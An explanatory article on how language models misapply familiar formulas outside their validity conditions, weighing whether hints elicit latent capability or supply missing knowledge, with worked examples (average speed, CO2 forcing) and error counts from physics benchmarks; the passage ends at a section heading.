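# When a hint corrects a language model's wrong formula: capability or elicitation?

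## Wrong formulas, hints and the question they raise

Formula misapplication is the use of a real formula on a problem that doesn't meet the conditions for its validity. Both people and large language models do this. The result looks plausible because the formula is real and the arithmetic is usually correct. Adding a clarifying sentence to the question often corrects the answer, but researchers disagree about what that correction shows. The model may have had the capability all along, it may only be able to use information it is given, or it may still be unable to choose the right method alone. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models avoid nearly all such errors on a set of atmospheric-science problems when they can reason at length before answering. Smaller models, and large ones answering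 without that reasoning, still make them often.

### Two speeds over one road

If a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h and returns over the same road at 40 km/h, its average speed for the whole trip is 48 km/h, as the CBU statistics Wiki's *Using harmonic means to average rates* shows for these same speeds. The quick answer, 50, is halfway between the two speeds. It is too high because the car spends one and a half times as long at 40 km/h as at 60.

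Suppose the road is 120 km long. The trip out takes 2 hours and the trip back takes 3, so the car covers 240 km in 5 hours, which is 48 km/h. The length of the road does not matter. For a road of length d and speeds v1 and v2, the two legs take d/v1 and d/v2 hours, and

average speed = 2d / (d/v1 + d/v2) = 2·v1·v2 / (v1 + v2).

With 60 and 40 this is 4,800/100 = 48. Mathematicians call it the harmonic mean of the two speeds.

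If the car instead drives for an hour at 60 km/h and then for an hour at 40, it covers 100 km in 2 hours, so 50 is correct. When the car spends the same time t at each speed, its average speed is (v1·t + v2·t)/2t = (v1 + v2)/2. Underground Mathematics' *Averages* derives the average speeds for equal times and for equal distances, and subtracts the second from the first. The difference is (v1 − v2)²/(2(v1 + v2)), so on an equal-distance trip the plain average is too high whenever the speeds differ. At 60 and 40 km/h it is 2 km/h too high. At 60 and 50 the error would be under half a kilometre per hour, and rounding could hide it.

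The plain average is the standard formula here, the familiar one a solver tries first. Its validity condition, which must hold for the formula to give the right answer, is that the traveler spends equal time at each speed. The equal-times version of the question is therefore an inside problem, where the condition holds, and the equal-distance version is an outside problem, where it fails.

When rates are averaged with an arithmetic mean, the weights must match the rate's denominator. A speed is kilometres per hour, so the right weights are hours, and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. Feehan and Wrigley-Field (2021), in *How do populations aggregate?*, prove the same rule for death rates, which are deaths divided by the time people spent at risk. They show that an arithmetic mean weighted by time at risk gives the overall rate, as does a harmonic mean weighted by deaths, the numerator. The return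 trip needs a harmonic mean because it fixes kilometres, which are the numerator of a speed.

Growth rates need the geometric mean because they multiply. Gavin (2005), in *Arithmetic Mean, Harmonic Mean and Geometric Mean*, lists yearly returns of 10, −20, 0, −10 and 20%. Their plain average is zero, but the investment loses about 1% a year (Gavin gets 5% by using 0.90 where 1.10 belongs). Group percentages need the group sizes as weights. In The Math Doctors' *Weighted Averages*, 20% of 50 people and 80% of 500 people make 74.5% of the total, not the 50% that a plain average gives.

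### What one answer from a model is worth

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The result is a sampled answer, one draw from all the answers the model could have given to that prompt.

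This makes a single answer weak evidence. Suppose a model answers the car question with 48 in a fifth of its draws and 50 in the rest. Someone who asks once will probably see 50. If they then add a hint and see 48, they may credit the hint with a change that came only from drawing again. Even if the hint has no effect, a wrong answer would be followed by a right one in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of such trials.

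Averages over many questions vary less between runs than results on a single question. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on Arabic-centred models, gives scores from three runs on each benchmark, and almost 90% of them vary by less than a point. The benchmarks that vary most tend to be small, with 100 or 180 questions, and an anecdote about a hint involves only one. Always choosing the most likely token, rather than sampling at random, doesn't reduce the variation much. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, method and task 30 times and found a similar spread with random sampling off. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that correctness also varies between paraphrases of one question, and a hint changes the wording, whatever else it does.

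The usual remedy is to ask many times and report pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k sampled attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses this simple form. For the model that gets the car question right a fifth of the time, pass@1 is 20%, pass@5 is 67% and pass@20 is 99%.

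Nobody knows p in advance, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, where n is larger than k, and counting the correct ones, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Their model Codex, an early code-writing system from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, so a single sample missed much of what it could do.

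Pass@k can also mislead. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a pass@100 of 39%, but someone who asks it only once will almost always get a wrong answer. The measure also counts a lucky 48 the same as a reasoned one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that pass@k assumes the samples are independent draws for the same prompt. A question with a hint is a different prompt, so a fair comparison needs one set of samples with the hint and another without.

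### Four places where a solution can fail

To reach 48 with a formula, a solver has to notice that the plain average's validity condition fails, since the average needs equal times and the question gives equal distances. It also has to recall a formula that does hold, commit to it, write the solution with it, and then calculate.

Each failure can look different in the written working. A solver that never notices the error gives 50 without comment. One that notices but cannot recall the right formula may remark that 50 is wrong and then guess, perhaps with the geometric mean, which gives 49. One that fails to commit mentions the harmonic mean but still reports 50. A slip in the calculation can produce almost any number. For example, swapping the two time weights gives 52.

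Commitment is listed separately because a solver can reject the plain average and still use it. Ran and colleagues asked models whether the standard formula held for a problem and found that they often answered no and then used it anyway. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe a related weakness, in which models often stick to learned patterns after the context has shifted. They compare it to poor inhibitory control in people, which is difficulty suppressing a default response.

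The final answer alone rarely shows which failure occurred, because failures of noticing, recall and commitment can all produce 50. The written working helps, though it need not match the computation that produced the answer. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because a solver that always divides total distance by total time gets both the inside and the outside problem right without noticing that the plain average would have failed on one of them. Ran and colleagues note that the models they trained might have answered both versions correctly either by choosing between two formulas or by using one general formula throughout.

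### How much a hint supplies

A hint is text added to a problem to steer the solution without stating the final answer. Hints range from a remark that would fit any problem to most of the solution's steps.

| Level | For the car problem | What it supplies | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Check your method." | Nothing specific to the problem | All four steps |
| Warning | "The plain average of the speeds is wrong here." | The noticing | Finding a replacement, committing to it, calculating |
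| Concept | "Think of the harmonic mean." | The noticing, by implication, and the name of the method | The formula behind the name, and its use |
| Principle | "Average speed is total distance over total time." | The rule from which the formula follows | Working out the two times, then the division |
| Formula | "Use 2·v1·v2/(v1 + v2)." | The noticing and the recall | Putting in two numbers |
| Partial solution | "If the road is 120 km long, the legs take 2 and 3 hours." | The method and half the calculation | Dividing 240 by 5 |

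General reminders seem to do little. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested one on six models choosing actions in household tasks where, for instance, a mug must be heated before it goes on the table. Adding "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" changed success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. A worked example of the right ordering helped some models more, raising one's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, but the best model dropped from 89.7% to 85.3%.

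The reminder "check your method" adds no information when it is part of the original question, but when it is sent after the model has answered 50, it weakly suggests that 50 is wrong. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a method for training models on hard problems, uses a series of increasingly strong hints that starts with feedback on a failed attempt, so even the weakest hint depends on someone having found the failure.

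The principle is hard to place in the order because it gives away less algebra than the formula but holds for every trip. The bare formula would turn a correct 50 into a wrong 48 if the car drove for equal times at each speed.

Several training methods search for the smallest hint that works. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three tiers of hints: a key concept or formula, then an outline of a plan, then a concrete calculation step. It starts with the most abstract hint and stops at the first correct solution. The model trains without hints for the first 15% of the run, because it can learn to solve some seemingly impossible problems with a little practice. The paper calls these problems "pseudo-hard" and keeps the hints for the rest. The search is sensible, but the tiers are too coarse for the question here. Concepts and formulas share a tier, yet in the car problem the hint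 "harmonic mean" leaves the model to recall a formula that the other hint gives it.

A hint's length is a poor guide to how much it supplies. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model write hints for competition mathematics at several levels of abstraction. Hints that named a strategy averaged 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solution. The instructions forbade giving away the answer, but an audit found the answer or something equivalent in 1.4% of the strategy hints, and in 4.2% when a smaller model wrote them. The car formula is shorter than most of those hints, yet it leaves the model only arithmetic to do.

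When a hint is part of a solution, the amount of help can be measured. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) revealed a chosen fraction of a worked solution, either its opening part or a random selection of its words, and found that average accuracy rose smoothly as the fraction grew. The opening part helped little until most of the solution was visible, while the random words helped more evenly. On a set of school-level word problems, models in one family scored close to zero unless their training had used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models with roughly a thousandth of that training scored above 7%. Even a weak model will get some answers right if the prompt contains enough of the solution, so its success is weak evidence of what it could do alone.

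Results on single problems change less smoothly with hint length than averages do. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasing numbers of steps from a reasoning trace and found that, for 68 to 75% of problems, success at one length did not guarantee success at the next. Chance variation between samples may explain part of this, but extra text can also distract the model.

### Three readings of a successful hint

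Suppose a model answers 50 in nearly every sample without a hint and 48 in nearly every sample with one, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Perhaps the hint released latent knowledge, information stored in the model that its ordinary answers do not show. The hint would then be a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools or light training. The higher score would be an elicitation gain, a rise in measured performance that comes from changing the way of asking while the model stays the same. *Hint Tuning* found that between 23 and 33% of its problems became solvable once the model received a few steps of reasoning, and attributes this to "latent capabilities that targeted hints can activate". That reading is generous, since the steps contained part of the solution. The evidence for latent knowledge is much stronger when the hint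 is only a warning. Such a warning does not supply the harmonic mean, so if the model then reliably gives the correct average for new pairs of speeds, the method must have come from the model.

The hint may instead have supplied missing knowledge. In that case, the model could not produce the formula and only put two numbers into the one it was given. This shows a useful ability to apply information, but that is different from already having the information. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, is closer to this view. It treats repeated failure on a hard problem as a deficiency in the model's capabilities, then searches five levels of hint for the least information that repairs it. But a model that had the formula and could not retrieve it would also fail without the hint and succeed with it. Ran and colleagues make this point about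 their own results, in which stating the correct formula recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The remaining possibility is that the hint covered a reasoning gap, a lasting failure to recognise, choose or carry out the right method unaided. Whoever wrote "the plain average is wrong here" first had to see that the distances were equal, and the model may not get such help on the next problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains one model to write short hints for another, describes a small version of this problem. When the help was introduced with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", some solutions opened with "Given the hint", which the model would be unlikely to write on a problem without one. The paper judges such solutions less likely to carry over to unhinted problems.

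A reasoning gap does not rule out latent knowledge. A model may store the formula for the harmonic mean and apply it correctly after a one-line warning, yet answer 50 whenever the warning is missing. Whether such a model has the capability depends partly on how one defines "capability".

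## Reported cases and counts of wrong-formula errors

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter language model to answer word problems by writing short Python programs. On one problem about diluting acid with water, adding the hint "calculate the volume of acid in the solution" raised the model's success rate from under 10% to 40%.

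Diluting 10 litres of 30% acid to 20% takes 5 litres of water. The solution holds 3 litres of acid, which adding water doesn't change, and 3 litres is 20% of 15 litres. A solver might instead reason that the strength has to fall by a third and add a third more liquid, 3.3 litres, which leaves the acid at 22.5%. A hint to work out the volume of acid points the solver to the one quantity that stays the same, but the solver still has to find the equation.

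The jump is unlikely to be due to chance. Austin and colleagues drew 80 samples per problem in their main tests, and if they did so here, a gap of 30 points is more than four times its standard error. But the model could already solve the problem occasionally. If its success rate without the hint was 5%, it would have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 20 attempts, the same chance as in two attempts with the hint. The hint made a rare solution common, which fits better with the model already having the relevant knowledge than with it lacking that knowledge. Still, Austin and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate what a hint can do, and they say they did not evaluate the effect thoroughly. They also note that the model followed the hint only indirectly, and that its line-by-line explanation misdescribed one of the intermediate values.

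The same team compared hints with extra samples on 50 programming problems. People read the model's failed program and replied with one-sentence corrections, up to four per problem. One correction raised the share of problems solved from 30% to 55%, more than drawing five samples did, and four corrections raised it to over 65%. But some corrections supplied facts missing from the question. One task asked for the most common words in a dictionary, and the requirement to return the top four in descending order appeared only in the test cases.

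### A definition and a construction

GPT-4's trouble with focal distance looks more like missing knowledge. In *CONIC10K*, Wu, Hui and colleagues (2023) tested models on Chinese senior high school problems about conic sections, such as ellipses and hyperbolas. Ellipses and hyperbolas each have two points called foci, and in these problems the focal distance is the distance between them. For the ellipse x²/25 + y²/9 = 1, each focus lies √(25 − 9) = 4 from the centre, so the focal distance is 8. On such questions, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo often gave half the correct value, which would be 4 here.

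Wu and colleagues asked both models what the term means, in Chinese and in English. The models kept defining it as the distance from the centre to one focus, which accounts for the factor of two. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models lacked the concept, perhaps because the term is uncommon in English text. The models may also have been following a different convention, since some English reference works use "focal distance" for the distance from the centre. In either case, a bare warning that the answer is wrong would not supply the intended definition. A hint that states the definition might well fix the answer, but that would show only that the model can double a number. This was one weakness among many. GPT-4 solved only 15.5% of a 200-problem sample, and 26% after translation into English.

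The education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides reported the opposite case, in which a model knows a method but doesn't use it. They gave ChatGPT-4 a problem from Plato, in which Socrates asks a boy to double the area of a square. The boy doubles the side, which makes the area four times as large. The new side should be √2 times the old one, which is the length of the original square's diagonal, so the geometric solution is to build the new square on that diagonal.

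According to the University of Cambridge, ChatGPT-4 answered with algebra and resisted the researchers' attempts to lead it into the mistake the boy makes in Plato's text. It kept to algebra when they complained that its answer was only an approximation, but gave the geometric construction after they said they were disappointed that it could not provide an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet it showed full knowledge of Plato's text when they asked about it.

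The separate question about Plato makes this case better evidence of latent knowledge than the acid problem, but it is weaker evidence about formula misapplication because the algebra was not wrong. The complaint was also a hint, because "exact" rules out a decimal answer and "elegant" points away from algebra.

ChatGPT-4 made a real error on a variant of the problem, in which the researchers asked it to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. When they pressed it for a geometric solution, it claimed that none exists because the rectangle's diagonal doesn't work. It was right about the diagonal, since a 3 by 4 rectangle has a diagonal of 5, while the doubled rectangle needs sides of about 4.24 and 5.66. But those lengths are the diagonals of squares built on the sides 3 and 4, so Socrates' construction works when applied to each side in turn. Marco thought it very unlikely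 that the false claim came from the model's training text, and the researchers interpreted it as an improvisation based on the earlier discussion of the square. They warn against reading too much into the exchange, since they could see only what the chatbot wrote.

### Counts from physics benchmarks

Cases like these can't show how common the error is. Several physics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with reference answers, give a better idea because their authors sorted wrong answers by cause.

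Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSICS*, collected 1,034 problems from physics doctoral qualifying exams. In a 2026 revision, they analysed the errors of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small reasoning model that solved 74% of the 794 test problems. After they excluded failures in which the model ran out of space and those without a clearly identifiable error, 173 wrong answers remained from 118 problems, since many problems have several parts. In 40 of these answers (23.1%), Qwen had used the wrong physical law or model, or had left out an effect that mattered. This was the largest of their seven error categories.

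One of those 40 is a clear case of a misapplied formula. The problem describes an iron rod, magnetised along its length and bent into a ring with a narrow gap, and asks for the magnetic field in the gap. Qwen3.5-9B treated the two cut ends as sheets of electric current and used the formula for the field between such sheets. That formula is valid for current sheets, but a rod magnetised along its length has no such current on its ends, and the answer had the wrong sign.

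Zhao and colleagues counted some other misapplied formulas in different categories. One problem is to find the frequency an observer sees while moving past a light source at speed v. The correct answer is the classical formula multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Qwen3.5-9B wrote that the exact treatment would be relativistic, but it gave the classical formula on the guess that the question came from a textbook chapter where that was the expected answer. At 60% of the speed of light, this answer is 20% too low. Zhao and colleagues counted it as an unwarranted assumption, a category with 19 answers. Moving all 19 to the wrong-law category would raise that category's share from 23% to 34%.

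The relativistic formula that the model dropped from its working looks right, but it did not apply to this problem either. It holds only when the observer moves straight towards or away from the source, and this observer passes to one side. At the closest point the formula gives no change in frequency, whereas the correct answer at 60% of the speed of light is an increase of 25%.

A familiar convention can mislead a model just as a familiar formula can. In a problem about two metal cylinders, one inside the other, the figure labels the inner radius b and the outer radius a. Qwen3.5-9B assumed the usual order, with a as the inner radius, and got the signs wrong. Zhao and colleagues counted the error as a misreading of the figure.

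In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prepared 520 problems, mostly graduate-level, on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the wrong answers. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the response, and it could choose several of eight categories for each response. The category for misused concepts and models is close to formula misapplication, and its example in the instructions is using Newtonian mechanics at speeds where relativity matters.

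Wang and colleagues write that this category makes up 66.5% of errors for GPT-4o and under 35% for two stronger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Their table of counts shows a much smaller gap, with 294 such labels out of 426 (69%) for GPT-4o, 172 out of 318 (54%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 147 out of 296 (50%) for o3. The figures under 35% may be shares of all 520 questions, since 172 and 147 are 33% and 28% of 520. But 294 is 57% of 520, not 66.5%, so the counts are safer to use.

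By those counts, stronger models misuse concepts in a smaller share of their errors, but not consistently. QwQ-32B had the lowest score on this benchmark, yet only 43% of its error labels were for misused concepts and models. More than a quarter were for broken or incomplete output, which lowered the other shares.

GPT-4o was also a poor judge of these answers. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.56 between its marks and human experts' ratings. The label on one of their published examples is debatable. The problem asks for the lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical particles. o3's answer was four times too long, and the error was labelled a mathematical or logical mistake. But o3 had taken the strength of the interaction directly from a coefficient in the given equation, which is right when the particles involved are all different. With two identical particles,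 the strength doubles and the decay is four times as fast. A physicist could fairly say that o3 used a rule outside its validity condition.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, randomly sampled 100 wrong answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to olympiad-level problems and put each in one of six categories. The random sampling makes the share of each category easier to interpret. Misapplied physical laws made up 25%, give or take about eight points for a sample of that size. Another category, "physical perception", made up 31%, and the two are hard to tell apart. In their example of a misapplied law, the model took the statement that a rope's tension is zero to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and so missed one of two solutions. That could equally be a misreading of the situation.

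Xu and colleagues also tested written solution hints on six models. The hints changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.3 points, while diagrams of the physical process added up to 2.7 points. The acid problem, a single chosen case in which a hint quadrupled success, is evidently a weak guide to the average effect of hints.

The strongest models now make few errors to classify. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95%, so each got at most three wrong. Most of the weaker models' errors were conceptual. The stronger models usually applied the right physics but still made calculation mistakes, ignored instructions, or made what Liu and colleagues call "strong-prior" errors, in which a familiar formula or convention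 replaces the one the problem asks for.

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that solved 71 of the 75 problems, made such an error with a conserved charge. The problem fixed the scale of the charge, and on that scale the answer is

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

where Q and g are quantities that the problem defines, e is the coupling constant and θ is another constant. Kimi-K3 derived exactly this. It then multiplied the result by e, so that the first term would be the electric charge in its usual form, and reported Q + θe²g/8π². Here the correct answer is in the working, so recall and calculation had both succeeded and only commitment failed. A reminder to keep the scale given in the problem might have been enough, and it would have supplied no physics.

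The "conceptual" label is less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues apply it to an error that GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, made when counting the lines in a particle diagram. The model counted one end instead of two for each internal line of one type, although it correctly counted both ends for the other type. Another team might have called this a calculation error.

### Shares, rates and missing formulas

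The share of a model's errors that are wrong-law errors depends on how many other errors it makes, so it is a poor measure of how often the model uses a wrong law. Dividing the number of wrong-law errors by the total number of problems gives a rough rate.

| Model | Source | Category closest to formula misapplication | Share of sorted errors | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Zhao and colleagues | Wrong law or model, or a missing effect | 23% | At least 4% |
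| Claude Opus 4.6 | Xu and colleagues | Misapplied physical laws | 25% | About 18% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | Misused concepts and models | 69% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wang and colleagues | Misused concepts and models | 54% | 33% |
| o3 | Wang and colleagues | Misused concepts and models | 50% | 28% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same share, but Claude's rate is several times higher, mainly because it failed its olympiad problems far more often than Qwen failed its own set. The two models faced different problems and different labels, so these figures don't show that Claude is worse at physics. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer. On condensed matter physics, GPT-4o's share is 1.4 times o3's, and its rate is twice o3's.

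Even that comparison may make o3 look better than it is. The experts marked around 370 or more of o3's answers to the 520 questions wrong, but GPT-4o attached only 296 labels to o3's answers, so at least 70 wrong answers have no label.

The best current models must rarely fail because of a wrong law, whatever share of their failures wrong laws cause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 90.4% of the problems without figures in Zhao and colleagues' set, so wrong laws can account for failure on at most 9.6% of them.

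Counts of wrong answers also leave out faulty methods that reach a correct result. Liu and colleagues had a model check whether the written derivations supported the correct answers, and it found that on average 7.2% did not. In one, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick derived a quantity incorrectly, then used the correct expression for it in the next step without explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may retrieve some such results from memory. That possibility weakens any scheme that sorts errors by reading the working.

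Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about labels. If they know in advance what number the standard formula gives, a program can count the wrong answers that match it, without anyone judging the reasoning. But this count would not show whether a model lacks the right formula or failed to recall it. Zhao and colleagues call their largest category "lack of professional knowledge", but a wrong law in one sampled answer could have either cause.

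Telling them apart requires a further question, like the request for a definition that exposed the focal-distance error. For the magnetised ring, one could ask Qwen3.5-9B whether a rod magnetised along its length carries a current on its end faces. If it reliably answered no, the model had the fact available but had not used it.

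## Matched problems: what a warning does and what the formula does

Ran and colleagues used both kinds of check in one experiment. They counted the wrong answers that matched the standard formula's value and, in some runs, asked the model whether the formula held.

The experiment covers 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, with some from neighbouring fields such as hydrology and oceanography. In each, a familiar formula works up to a known limit, and a different one applies beyond it. For example, dividing the heat a snowpack absorbs by the heat it takes to melt ice gives the amount of meltwater only if the snow is already at 0 °C. Colder snow has to warm up first, which in one of the problems reduces the melt from 38.9 to 28.2 mm. One author checked every formula and its limit against the textbook or paper it came from, and a second repeated the checks independently.

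### Doubling carbon dioxide

Radiative forcing is the change that an added gas makes to the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off, in watts per square metre. Near a concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm), each extra ppm of carbon dioxide adds about 0.0191 W/m². A doubling adds 280 ppm, so the linear rule gives 0.0191 × 280 = 5.35 W/m². But each further ppm adds less than the one before, and the forcing follows a logarithm:

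forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/280),

where C is the new concentration in ppm. For a doubling this is 5.35 × 0.693 = 3.71 W/m², so the linear rule is 44% too high.

For small increases, the two rules nearly agree. If the concentration rises by a fraction x, the linear answer is too high by a factor of x/ln(1 + x). That factor is 1.02 for a 4% rise (to about 291 ppm) and 1.15 for a rise of about 31% (to 368 ppm).

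Those two factors match Ran and colleagues' rules for accepting problems. The standard formula had to come within 2% of the correct answer on an inside problem and miss by at least 15% on the matching outside problem. Since grading allows a 5% error, a solver that always uses the linear rule passes every inside problem and fails every outside one. No problem uses a concentration between the two limits, where a wrong method could pass or fail by a small margin.

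Each mechanism has a template, a problem text with gaps for the numbers, which produces four versions:

| Version | For carbon dioxide | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | A small rise from 280 ppm | Nothing |
| Outside | A doubling to 560 ppm | Nothing |
| Outside with a warning | The same doubling | A sentence saying that the standard treatment does not hold |
| Outside with a formula hint | The same doubling | A sentence stating the correct formula |

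Every version includes all the quantities the correct formula needs, and neither the plain outside version nor the warning names that formula. With 20 sets of numbers for each mechanism, there are 5,760 problems.

Models answered by writing a short program, which the researchers ran. If the program failed to run or returned nothing they could grade, the model could repair it, with up to five attempts in all. This procedure removes most arithmetic errors, so those that remain are more likely to come from the choice of method.

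### What the two hints recovered

Ran and colleagues tested nine models with up to 31 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. They ran seven of them both with and without "thinking", the long written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and the other two only without it. In all 16 configurations, accuracy was lower on outside problems than on inside ones. The smallest gap was 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 23.5), for Google's Gemma 4 31B with thinking. The largest was 57.1 points (45.6 to 68.5), for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B without it. The gap was 27.6 points (15.5 to 40.3) for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that they ran only without thinking in this test.

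A model can score lower on one of two matched versions for reasons other than misapplying a formula. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as stories that need the same mathematics. GPT-5 solved 90% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, in their original form, 80% as stories, and 67% when the stories also hid some of the conditions in small sub-problems. The formulas that were valid for the original problems were still valid for the rewrites. The models often failed at an earlier step, turning the text into mathematics.

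Ran and colleagues found that 32 to 69% of the open models' wrong outside answers, and 46% of DeepSeek's, were within 2% of the standard formula's value. A wrong answer could fall almost anywhere, so a match that close is strong evidence that the model used the standard formula. The other wrong answers may include failed attempts at the right formula, but nobody sorted them by cause.

The warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, depending on the configuration. The formula hint closed most of the gap, leaving accuracy on outside problems between 8 points below and 14 points above accuracy on inside problems. Only 6 of the 16 configurations met a stricter test that Ran and colleagues had set in advance, which required the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie within 10 points of zero.

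A model can do better on the outside problem than on the inside one. The inside version doesn't state its formula either, so the model still has to recall the standard one, and smaller models often need help with that too. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on 169 ordinary textbook problems with and without the formulas and constants from the original texts. The supplied material raised Qwen3.5-9B from 69.0 to 87.6%, but GPT-5.5 only from 96.1 to 97.8%, both without thinking. Part of what the formula hint recovers on outside problems may therefore be ordinary help with recall, which has little to do with formulas breaking down. The experiment has no inside version with its own formula stated, which would have measured that part.

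The warning's small effect also depends on which problems the experiment contains. A solver told that the snowmelt formula has failed can work out a replacement, since the missing heat must have gone into warming the snow. The logarithm for carbon dioxide comes from detailed calculations of how the atmosphere absorbs radiation and can't be worked out from the problem, so the warning doesn't help a solver that doesn't recall it. Ran and colleagues say that their problems emphasise relatively uncommon formulas, and found that the mechanism accounted for 44% of the variation in outside accuracy. In the opening car problem, the right answer follows from the definition of speed, so a warning there should help more than these averages suggest.

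### Prompts that don't name the formula

Ran and colleagues also tried to get the models to do the checking themselves. In the judge-first experiment, a model had to decide whether the standard treatment held for the numbers given. If it decided that the treatment did not hold, one version of the next prompt repeated this verdict and asked for a solution consistent with it, while the other only asked for a solution. Repeating the verdict changed accuracy by less than a percentage point across all 425 outside problems.

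One reason is that the models rarely rejected the standard treatment. Qwen3.5-9B did so on 18.1% of the outside problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 13.4% and Qwen3-8B on 1.6%. For Qwen3-8B that is about seven problems, so its overall accuracy could barely have changed. On the rejected problems alone, repeating the verdict changed accuracy by +2.5 points for DeepSeek (−1.9 to 8.4) and −6.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B (−26.9 to 14.7). The second interval is too wide to rule out a useful effect.

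The recall-first prompt told the model to recall the relevant formulas before solving. Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on outside problems (−5.2 to 8.1), which could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11.3 (4.9 to 18.4). Ran and colleagues describe their prompts of this kind as having little effect. But Qwen3.5-9B's gain was larger than what the warning recovered in any configuration, although the two experiments used different sets of problems. The prompt contains no physics, so the formulas behind that gain must have come from Qwen3.5-9B, which means that for at least some mechanisms the model had the right formula but didn't use it without the prompt.

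The handbook experiment tested the opposite situation, in which the right formula is available but the model has to find it. Ran and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, again with thinking turned off, outside problems from 17 mechanisms. It solved 23% of them unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% when the prompt stated only the right formula.

These 17 mechanisms were harder than average for DeepSeek, which solved about two-thirds of the outside problems in a later run on nearly the full set. Even so, recall cannot explain the 43-point difference between the handbook and the single formula, because the formula was in the prompt both times. With the handbook, DeepSeek still had to recognise that the usual formula failed and pick the right replacement from 60 candidates. A long list may also distract a model, so poor judgement may not account for the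 whole difference. But stating a single formula does more than fill a gap in memory, because it also identifies which formula to use.

### Rejecting a formula and using it anyway

In another run, Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to report, along with each answer, whether the standard formula was valid. It answered "no" on 32% of outside problems and 6% of inside ones, a difference of 26.5 points (16.5 to 37.4), so its verdicts were better than guesses. In the judge-first experiment, DeepSeek rejected the standard treatment on only 13.4% of outside problems, so the way of asking evidently affects how often a model rejects the formula.

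DeepSeek's verdicts on the formula had no visible effect on its mistakes. Its wrong answers matched the standard formula's value 52% of the time when it had called the formula valid and 53% of the time when it had called it invalid.

Among wrong answers, DeepSeek used the given formula about as often when it had rejected that formula as when it had flagged no problem. These figures exclude any cases where rejecting the formula led DeepSeek to the right one, so they don't rule out that flagging the problem sometimes helps. DeepSeek also recorded its verdict as an extra entry in its program's output, and may have written that entry after the calculation.

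The model probably often had no replacement formula. The task requires a number, and a model that knows the linear rule is wrong but cannot recall the logarithm can only calculate with the linear rule. If so, many apparent failures to commit were failures of recall. This would also fit DeepSeek's 97% score when the prompt stated the right formula, since it then had no trouble abandoning the standard one.

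But missing formulas don't explain every case. One problem in the earlier benchmark asks for a typical speed of rising warm air, which depends on the cube root of the heat flow at the ground. The text gives the average heat flow through the whole layer and says that the flow falls steadily to zero at the top, so the value at the ground is twice the average and the speed is 3.53 m/s. Using the average in the formula gives 2.80 m/s. In the benchmark paper, Ran and colleagues report a program in which the model correctly described the number as a layer average and then used it as the value at the ground. The missing step was to double that number, so this looks like a failure to act on something the model had already written down.

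### Why the best models score 97 to 99% on the traps

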